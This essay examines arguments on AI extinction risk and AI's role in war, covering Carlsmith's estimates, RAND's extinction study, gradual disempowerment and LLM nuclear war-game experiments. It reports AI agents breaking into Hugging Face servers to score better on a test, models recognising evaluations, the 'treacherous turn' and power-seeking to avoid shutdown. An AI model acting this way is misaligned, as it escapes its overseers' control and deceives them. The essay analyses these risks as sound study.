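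I. J. Good's intelligence explosion is an argument that AI would quickly pass the human level. Suppose a machine takes 12 months to design a successor that works twice as fast, and each successor designs one twice as fast as itself. The designs take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and the total never exceeds 24 months, however many there are. But if each design is also twice as hard as the last, every one takes 12 months and there is no explosion. The argument depends on whether machines get better at design faster than design gets harder, and Good had no measurements of either.

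In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) objected that no AI system had shown it could improve itself autonomously. This objection is now partly out of date, since METR found it plausible that AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research. But people were still in charge, so such a doubling would not be an intelligence explosion, and it does not show how long the acceleration can last.

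The extinction argument can also be made without assuming an intelligence explosion. In a paper on what they call "survival stories", the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne (2025) discuss the objection that "superintelligence" may be meaningless because intelligence is a bundle of abilities with no single scale. They reply that AI systems of roughly human intelligence could also threaten humanity.

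Greater intelligence does not automatically bring control. People often say that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are cleverer, but Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a broader case against expecting rapid change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They consider AI normal in the way that electricity and the internet are, as an important technology that society takes a long time to adopt because companies have to build products around it and people have to change how they work. In an interview that O'Reilly published, Narayanan cited an admission by OpenAI's Sam Altman that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users, and fewer than 7% of paying users, had been using the company's more advanced reasoning models on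 a given day. Narayanan did not expect self-improving AI to be an exception. In June 2026 his and Kapoor's newsletter still described AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence".

The journalist Derek Thompson calls the essay one of the wisest pieces he has seen on AI and quotes the AI researcher François Chollet's view that AI "cannot operate without supervision". Others reject its thesis. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the essay's claims of slow adoption and strict speed limits on AI progress. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a technology can have gradual effects and still be unlike earlier ones.

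Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about hospitals and law firms, but slow adoption offers less protection against accidents like the 2026 Hugging Face break-in. No customer had adopted the main model behind it. An AI that needs supervision to do a job well may still do a great deal of damage without it.

### Could people correct it in time?

People have often restricted dangerous technologies after seeing what they could do. Carlsmith mentions nuclear accidents, which led several countries to cut back on nuclear power, and human cloning, which people have avoided mainly for ethical reasons. He expects early AI failures to prompt recalls, laws and perhaps international bans. The philosophy paper *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses a similar argument from the popular press, that there will be many checkpoints at which people can intervene.

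Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without first solving alignment. Engineers can limit a system's permissions, audit it and install automatic cut-offs. They also argue that nobody will hand important decisions to a system that has not proved reliable on less important ones, so a machine that took orders too literally would fail long before it became powerful.

This is good advice about systems that people choose to trust, but OpenAI's agents gained access to Hugging Face's servers without anyone granting it. A trial period also works poorly if a system behaves well only during the trial, and researchers already suspect that some models recognise when they are being tested.

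Carlsmith describes several ways correction could fail. AI could improve so fast that people have little time to learn from small failures. Safety could be expensive, so careful companies could lose business to careless ones. A system could also behave well for years after release because defying people openly was not yet worth the risk of being caught.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that safety systems must keep working for a very long time, since they are asking whether humanity will survive for thousands of years. A system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year has only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years without failing. But a single failure need not cause extinction, because engineers can repair and improve the system unless the failure is so severe that nobody is left able to do so.

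### Would AI pursue aims that conflict with human survival?

The usual argument is that a capable AI would have a reason to avoid being switched off and to gain money, computers and influence, because these help with almost any aim. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. The argument doesn't require an AI to hate people, which hardly anyone expects. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even without any instinct for survival.

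Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks this confuses intelligence with a drive to dominate. In a 2019 Scientific American article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people got this drive from evolution, and that a machine that didn't evolve by competing for survival need not have it. In an online exchange with Russell that year, LeCun added that the coffee robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, and that engineers can write safeguards into its objective.

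LeCun is right that an AI's reason to seek power depends on its task. A system that answers one question and stops gains little from acquiring more computers. But companies now sell agents for jobs that take hours or days, and the longer the job, the more use an agent has for extra access. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found no public examples of AI systems seeking power against their makers' wishes. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face to do better on a test. This is a modest example of what instrumental convergence predicts. It required no drive to dominate and involved no wish to outlast the test or harm anyone.

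An AI could seek power without coming close to killing everyone. Carlsmith notes that an AI could gain power peacefully by selling useful services, and that developers might remove its tendency to hurt people even if they failed to remove its tendency to seek power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne expect a conflict anyway, because people and AI systems would compete for the same scarce resources and people plan to keep the systems under control.

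Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go furthest, arguing in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. In their view, nobody chooses the aims a model acquires in training. They compare training to evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food but produced descendants who love sweetness itself and invented sweeteners without calories. They expect training to produce aims just as far from what the trainers intended, and they think very few of the futures that best satisfied such aims would contain people. The machine would use people's land and energy for something else, and might kill them earlier to stop them from building a rival.

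El Louadi and Ben Romdhane reply that the opacity of AI models reflects their complexity and does not prove that they have strategies of their own. The comparison with evolution also has a weakness because, as Carlsmith observes, chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people control much of the process that produces an AI. They can test, retrain or discard a model.

Another hope is that a superintelligence would care about people at least a little. That might be enough, because Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and a machine with the resources of the solar system could leave Earth alone while giving up almost nothing. Yudkowsky has answered that the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, and that billionaires don't hand strangers $77 just because they would never miss it. He is right that the machine would still need a motive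 to spare Earth, but a weak one could be enough when the sacrifice is so small, and AI companies are trying to instil a much stronger one.

Carlsmith doubts that a sufficiently intelligent machine would realise that killing people is wrong, though others hope it would. He argues that if someone programmed an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent would not lead it to discover that it ought to win.

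### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith also split the argument into six steps and estimated the probability of each by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability | Running product | Main reason it might not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% | Progress could be slower |
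| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | Collections of narrower tools might do the same work |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than tempting ones that would | 40% | 21% | Training and testing might remove the problem |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller failures would prompt people to act |
| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% | People might still contain them |
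| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The future under AI might turn out well |

He called the result, about 5%, "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Modest increases in the individual probabilities can double the figure. For example, raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives 10.4%. Someone who now considers the first two steps certain, because companies are already building and selling very capable agents, would get almost 10% without changing anything else.

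A common objection is that splitting a claim into many steps makes it look less likely than it is. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so the combined probability comes out too low. Someone who never gives a step more than 80% cannot get a total above about 26% with six steps, or about 7% with twelve. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the later ones. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, many safeguards must have failed, which would make the next failure more likely.

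Carlsmith discusses both problems and adds that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his steps did not occur, so the product of his probabilities is a lower bound. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. He tried to reduce the bias by restating the argument with fewer steps and with hopeful wording. He also defends the method because some events do require many things to go wrong, and a single overall guess can hide that. The objection is a good reason to treat 5% as too low on his own assumptions, but it does not establish the right figure.

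Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list four ways humanity could survive. AI might never become powerful enough, people might ban it, its aims might be harmless, or people might detect and disable the dangerous systems. AI would destroy humanity only if none of these happened. The three argue that ruling out any significant risk would take unreasonable confidence in these possibilities.

The confidence needed depends on what counts as a significant risk. If all four stories are equally likely to succeed, a 68% chance for each brings the risk down to 1%, and that is not an outlandish level of confidence. But this assumes that each story keeps its 68% chance after the others have failed. If very rapid progress made a ban fail, the attempt to detect dangerous systems might well fail for the same reason.

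Neither calculation gives a probability of extinction. The three philosophers count near-extinction and a loss of personal autonomy as destruction, and Carlsmith defines catastrophe as human disempowerment. If half of the takeovers he describes killed everyone, his original figures would imply a 2.7% chance of extinction by 2070.

### Could an AI kill everyone?

The research organisation RAND studied this premise separately in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would try. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely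 scattered. They tried to disprove this by examining three threats that people often consider existential.

| Route | Main obstacle | RAND's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not hit everyone or irradiate all farmland | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | Isolated communities would survive the first wave | Could not tell whether extinction was likely, but could not rule it out |
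| Geoengineering, here deliberate heating of the planet | Someone would have to make and hide a vast quantity of gas | A true extinction threat, though it is unclear how AI would bring it about |

Extinction is much harder to cause than catastrophe. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 2,000 survivors out of eight billion, diseases would have to kill all but one person in four million. RAND thought a combination of pathogens could probably be almost that lethal to the people it reached, but an AI would still have to reach those who had isolated themselves.

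Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. According to Vermeer, a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the whole planet uninhabitable.

RAND concluded that an AI would need four things for any of these routes: the objective of causing extinction, control of key physical systems such as chemical plants, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer stresses that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but he thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

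The routes could also be combined. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's observation that a pathogen would not need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres. A small group of survivors would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that some cataclysms of the distant past might wipe out humans if they happened today. Still, Grey and Segerie cite an argument that an unrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely.

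### Does an AI in control need a weapon?

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, rejects RAND's approach. It argues that three researchers cannot predict what an AI far more intelligent than they are would do, and that RAND gave no reason why it would limit itself to three familiar methods. This is a fair criticism of any claim to have covered every route to extinction, but it is hard to test. One reader replied that the critics should have named a method RAND had missed.

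The Observatory argues more convincingly that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, only about 0.01% of the Dutch population. An AI might likewise need very little violence to take control. It could then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

This changes RAND's conclusion. Secretly making millions of tonnes of gas is difficult because people would stop anyone they caught doing it, but an AI that ruled would not need secrecy. Gaining power would largely satisfy two of RAND's four requirements, deception and control of physical systems. The Dutch example is not evidence that an AI would meet the other two. Most of the Dutch survived the occupation, and the Observatory itself writes that extinction would follow "if desired".

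An AI would also have to keep running without people. RAND found that if enough people died, the infrastructure that today's AI depends on would almost certainly shut down. A machine that needs human electricians has a strong reason to keep some alive, as Butler argued in 1863. General-purpose robots would remove that protection, so progress in robotics affects the risk of extinction even if the robots are harmless.

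Vermeer argues against shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. That is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and RAND's study of weapons cannot settle it. His other recommendations are easier to accept, because fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance would also help against human attackers.

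### Does gradual disempowerment end in extinction?

People could also lose power slowly, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse orders.

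If AI did the work, these reasons to look after people would weaken. Companies that kept strict human oversight would lose to faster rivals, and governments could fund themselves by taxing AI companies. A government that does not depend on its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them, and some oil-rich states are already a partial example. State support for people who had lost their jobs could also backfire, because they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

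Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people live comfortably but no longer influence what happens. In the absolute kind, they struggle to meet their basic needs in a rich economy because AI companies outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If the economy grew a hundredfold while people's share of income fell from nearly all of it to 1%, they would have about as much money as before. They would be no poorer if prices stayed the same, but if competition from AI made food and housing ten times as expensive, the same money would buy only a tenth as much of them.

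The paper says gradual disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes", but it supports this claim much less well than its claim that people would lose influence. Poverty would have to kill everyone, including people who grow their own food and buy almost nothing. They would be the hardest to reach, like the isolated communities in RAND's pandemic scenario. Something would have to take their land or make it unliveable. Gradual disempowerment is more likely to leave people powerless than to kill them all. But it would leave them unable to resist a later threat, so it could make extinction more likely without causing it directly.

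Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that events would unfold so smoothly. He argues that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out strikes, political movements and conflict. People respond to what they think a technology means, often before it arrives, and he expects the anticipation of superintelligent AI to cause upheavals of its own.

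Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and governments to use AI to predict and suppress unrest. Both sides could be right about different periods, since resistance has the best chance while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers, and it gets weaker as machines replace each group. Jedlička's view is not very reassuring either, because the resistance he expects includes major social conflict.

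### Which premise divides people most?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject an early step in the argument because they expect people to keep control of AI. For anyone who expects people to lose control, the premise about the AI's aims matters most. RAND and its critics agree, in effect, that an AI that ruled the world, could maintain itself and wanted to kill everyone could eventually do so, but they disagree about how hard it would be to reach that position. Yudkowsky and Soares also deny RAND's requirement that extinction be the AI's objective. They argue that extinction would be a side effect of almost any aim a superintelligence might have, much as a builder destroys an anthill without having anything against ants.

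Experts disagree more about this premise than about any other. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that current methods would produce machines with fatal aims, while LeCun thinks engineers can give machines safe ones. The closest step to this premise in Carlsmith's calculation is his 40% chance that safe systems are much harder to build than tempting but dangerous ones. Changing only that figure to 5% lowers his overall estimate to 0.6%, and changing it to 90% raises the estimate to 11.6%.

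Evidence has done little to narrow the gap, because an AI's aims are much harder to observe than its abilities. Interpretability tools cannot yet identify those aims reliably, and a model's behaviour is an imperfect guide to them. Grey and Segerie describe a "treacherous turn", in which a system seems to share human aims during training and reveals different ones once it is powerful enough. While people could still switch it off, such a system could pass the same tests as one that did share human aims.

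## Could AI start a war or make one more likely?

AI could make a war more likely, mainly if leaders act on bad information or advice from it in a crisis, but no war is known to have started because of AI. Automated systems could also escalate a clash faster than leaders can follow. A state could attack a rival to stop it from getting ahead in AI, or people could fight over whether anyone should build superior machines.

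### Could automated systems start a "flash war"?

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss, all within about half an hour. Nobody had decided to cause a crash, and much of the fall came from trading programs reacting to each other. Defense One (2015) explains that sellers outnumbered buyers of the e-mini, a contract whose value follows the stock market, so its price fell sharply. This frightened the rest of the market, many traders withdrew, and prices fell further.

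Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, warned in an article republished by the Washington think tank CNAS (2018) that military systems could interact in a way that causes a "flash war". Suppose two automated defence systems answer each other's every move with 20% more force. After 25 replies, the force is about 95 times its starting level. At one reply a second, this takes 25 seconds. If an officer has to spend an hour approving each reply, it takes 25 hours, which gives the two governments time to telephone each other.

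War differs from trading in ways that make it look both more and less dangerous. During the flash crash, an automatic safeguard paused trading in the e-mini for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, which they could do because every trade went through them. Nobody has that kind of authority over two armies or can undo a missile strike.

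Unlike the investors, who had deliberately let their programs trade, governments have not given programs permission to start wars. Ships and troops also move much more slowly than share prices. Cyberwarfare most resembles the stock market, because logistics hardly slow it down. Scharre told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI would probably be adopted fastest and most dangerously there.

Scharre considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic and prefers circuit breakers like those in financial markets. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, has made a similar proposal for military AI. But a country whose systems pause while its enemy's keep running is vulnerable. A circuit breaker that stops only attacks and leaves defences running would be easier to accept, though cyber operations can't always be clearly classified as attack or defence.

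A flash war might not need autonomous weapons. Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), imagined US and Chinese leaders authorising a limited nuclear exchange in May 2024 and being unsure afterwards what had caused it. In their story, neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons. This is fiction rather than evidence, but it illustrates why leaving the final decision to a human does not help much if machines have shaped everything that person knows.

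### Do AI models give dangerous advice in a crisis?

Norbert Wiener feared a machine that learned from war games and then helped decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues (2024) put AI models in war games, where they ran invented countries. Most of the models escalated, some began arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

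The best-known experiment of 2026 is by Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, in strikes limited to the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, which could destroy the enemy's homeland.

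| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened strategic strikes | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | One, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Two, both through simulated accidents |

Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or strike.

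### How much do these war games prove?

The 95% figure sounds worse than it is because it counts games rather than decisions. A LessWrong post titled *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* notes that even the most aggressive model chose strikes on military facilities or anything more severe in at most 11% of its actions. An average game had about 31 actions, so if each had a one-in-ten chance of being a nuclear strike, about 96% of games would include at least one.

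The post mainly objects to the simulated accidents. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with something one to three steps more severe. These accidents happened 46 times and turned two of GPT-5.2's choices into all-out nuclear war, which ended those games before either side could explain or apologise. Payne reports that the accidents caused both wars, but he also writes that GPT "proved willing" to go that far. The post is right that this wording is unfair to GPT-5.2, though the model had already chosen an expanded nuclear campaign in one case and a final nuclear warning in the other.

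The game also rewarded aggression, since a model could win by taking territory and lost if it was behind at the deadline. The briefing described one leader as unpredictable, so the models playing that leader behaved erratically partly because the role called for it.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to using such games to study human crises, arguing that war games are a way to observe human judgement, so a game between AI models is evidence only about AI models. They also find the models' escalation unsurprising, given their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Doubts expressed in private rarely reach the training data.

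This explains the behaviour well but isn't very reassuring, because an adviser that has learned mostly from threats may still recommend them.

Payne's experiment had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared humans with AI models in a game about a US–China crisis near Taiwan. In the study, 214 national security experts played in 48 teams, and the models simulated similar teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, but GPT-4 matched them on only 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

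The models were more likely than the experts to order the fleet to hold fire unless fired upon, but two of the three were more likely to use a new AI weapon for targeting. They were also poor at imitating individuals, since telling a model that all its players were pacifists, or that they were all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference. The game had no nuclear options and the models are now old, so we can't use it to judge whether human players would have used fewer nuclear weapons than Payne's models did.

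A much larger test produced less alarming results than Payne's. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though they recommended *threatening* to use them in 8% to 22% of answers. The models answered each question separately, not after 15 turns of a losing war, which may explain much of the difference.

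The models' inconsistency was more worrying. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and the models gave the same answer each time for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some runs and a non-nuclear response on others. An official who asked only once would see a confident answer and not know that the next run might contradict it.

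Details that should not matter can also change the advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on the same game in different languages. According to Jensen and colleagues, some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

These experiments have established that models can give escalatory and unstable advice, but not that a leader would follow it. Automation bias is a reason to think some would, at least when they are short of time, but a president deciding on nuclear war has more reason to be suspicious than a student in a flight simulator. Researchers have done much less to measure how such advice affects the people who receive it.

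### What does the Minab strike show about human review?

The US military already uses AI to help choose targets. Its Maven system, made by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to Newsweek's "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026). That averages one target every 86 seconds. If ten teams had shared the work around the clock, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. The actual time spent on each target could be much longer, because planners may have checked many of them before the war.

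On that first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. At least 123 of the dead were children.

The cause is disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, and that an internal Pentagon review blamed outdated satellite imagery, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises these findings, but its headline overstates them by naming only AI. The Pentagon had not published the review by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, "Outdated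 Intelligence, Stale Imagery", September 2026).

Palantir and Bloomberg could both be right. Software that recommends a target from old images may work as its makers intended and still result in a missile aimed at a school. A slower process would have used the same images but given people more time to ask how old they were.

David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a human made the final decision. Anthropic's Claude was reportedly part of the system at the time. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, also said that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's "Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used..." (June 2026). Even if a human did decide, that person may have only approved the system's output without monitoring it. To find out, we would need to know what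 the person saw, how long they had and how often they rejected a recommendation.

The military has since tightened its targeting procedures and is using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The new checks could work if they use newer or independent information, but checks that rely on the same database will probably repeat its mistakes.

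Advocates of AI targeting say that it makes strikes more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which increased after Maven was introduced. This does not prove that Maven caused the increase, since the number and type of strikes can change for other reasons, but the claim of greater accuracy still needs evidence.

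The governments had already chosen to fight when the mistake at Minab happened, so it is not an example of AI starting a war. The same mistake in peacetime, against a country with nuclear weapons, would be far more dangerous, though it would not necessarily lead to war. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States blamed outdated maps, and the two countries stayed at peace after a furious diplomatic dispute.

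### Have governments promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the others as Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The remaining two are Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and North Korea.

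In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has said that until nuclear weapons are eliminated, any decision to use them must rest with humans, not machines. In December 2025, the General Assembly passed a resolution about the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia voted against it, and such resolutions are not binding.

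These promises are worth having because they rule out Wiener's worst case, a machine that launches by itself. But the agreement between Biden and Xi covers only the decision, not the warnings and analysis that lead up to it. The 2022 promise is broader because it includes "informing" the decision, although a government could claim to keep it by having an officer read an AI's summary aloud to the president. Outsiders cannot check either promise because governments do not let rivals inspect their command systems.

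### Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI?

A government might start a war over AI because it expects a rival's AI to become too capable. Much of the debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. If a government expected a rival to reach AGI or superintelligence first and permanently dominate its country, attacking early could seem safer than waiting.

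In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that this danger could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence before it succeeded, starting with covert interference or cyberattacks and bombing data centres if necessary. Since every country would know this, none would openly bid for dominance.

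They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make it safer, they propose that countries agree in advance which kinds of sabotage are more serious, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

Critics mostly accept that states would be tempted to sabotage each other but doubt that this would be stable. Progress in AI is harder to recognise than a nuclear test or a missile launch, since a breakthrough might be a better training method that needs no new building. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes this its central objection. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that the victim may not know who attacked it or be able to retaliate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes similar criticisms in *Refining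 MAIM*, though it wants dangerous AI development stopped.

A country that can't see how far ahead its rival is may attack too early or too late. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to deterrence and argues that it could slow a race. But it also describes how better security could make matters worse, because missiles would be the only threat left if companies protected their data centres well enough to defeat cyberattacks.

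*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends MAIM against its critics. Its strongest point is that governments would be tempted to sabotage rivals whether or not anyone adopted MAIM as a policy, so they might as well prepare for it. This is a good argument for agreeing on rules, but it does not show that the rules would hold in a crisis.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered what has pushed states towards preventive attacks and estimated how likely one is over advanced AI. They concluded that the probability is low in absolute terms. They also thought that a country with AGI would be more likely to attack to keep its monopoly than a country without AGI would be to attack to stop a rival from gaining one.

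History offers some support for the low estimate. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet it did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building its own. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but unlike China, neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The risk of war depends more on leaders' beliefs about AI than on its actual capabilities. The revised version of the paper, as quoted by the newsletter Import AI, finds that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the first country to develop it to stay ahead.

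Suppose a government thinks that a rival's dominance would do it 100 units of harm, that a war would do it 30, and that an attack has a 40% chance of stopping the rival. If the government puts the chance of dominance at 50%, attacking would prevent 20 units of harm on average, which is less than the war would do. If it puts the chance at 90%, attacking would prevent 36 units, and war seems worthwhile even though the rival's AI hasn't changed.

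Exaggerated claims about AI could be dangerous in themselves. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) thinks there is a lot of hype about AI's effect on deterrence, particularly among people in the industry. But some officials take the idea of an attack seriously, and one former White House official has urged American agencies to work out what intelligence would justify extreme measures against a Chinese AGI project, including strikes on data centres.

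RAND has proposed an alternative called "AGI Rideout", in which the United States would make its AI industry and defences resilient enough to survive a rival's breakthrough. This would reduce the loss from a rival's dominance, which is 100 units in the example above. If the loss fell to 50, attacking would save only 18 units even at a 90% chance of dominance. Resilience also doesn't require knowing exactly how far the rival has got. MAIM depends on that information, which states probably can't get.

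### Hugo de Garis and the "artilect war"

In *The Artilect War* (2005), the Australian AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted that people would be able to build "artilects", or artificial intellects, vastly superior to humans by the end of the 21st century. "Cosmists" would want to build them as humanity's contribution to the universe, while "Terrans" would fear extinction and fight to stop them. He expected the dispute to be impossible to settle and to lead to a war that would kill billions of people. De Garis gave arguments for both sides and concluded that he was a Cosmist himself.

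The number of deaths comes from extending a graph of deaths in major wars over the previous two centuries. The Napoleonic Wars killed very roughly 5 million people, and the Second World War, 130 years later, killed about 70 million, or 14 times as many. Another 14-fold increase over the next 130 years gives about a billion deaths in a war around 2075.

AI is not a factor in this calculation, which would give the same answer for a war over oil or religion. The result also depends on where the graph ends. The deadliest wars since 1945 have killed a few million people each, and a line that included them would climb less steeply. Nuclear weapons make a war that kills a billion people possible, but the graph is not evidence that one is coming.

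The political forecast, that people would divide into two camps, has held up better. Some people now campaign to ban superintelligence while companies race to build it. But the camps are not evenly matched or clearly separated. Most Americans in both parties want AI kept under human control, and many of the people building AI say they fear it too. So far the two sides have fought mainly with open letters and proposed laws.

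Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, described the book's story in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) as a religious apocalypse, with a final battle and a higher form of life to come. This helps explain the story's appeal but doesn't show whether the forecast is right. De Garis's record in his own field is another reason for caution, because he aimed to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001 and did not succeed.

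The weakest part of the forecast may be the armies, because Cosmists and Terrans would need weapons on a scale that only governments have. If one government banned superintelligence and another insisted on building it, they could go to war, but that would be much like the preventive war that Burdette and Demelash considered unlikely.

### Could AI make war less likely?

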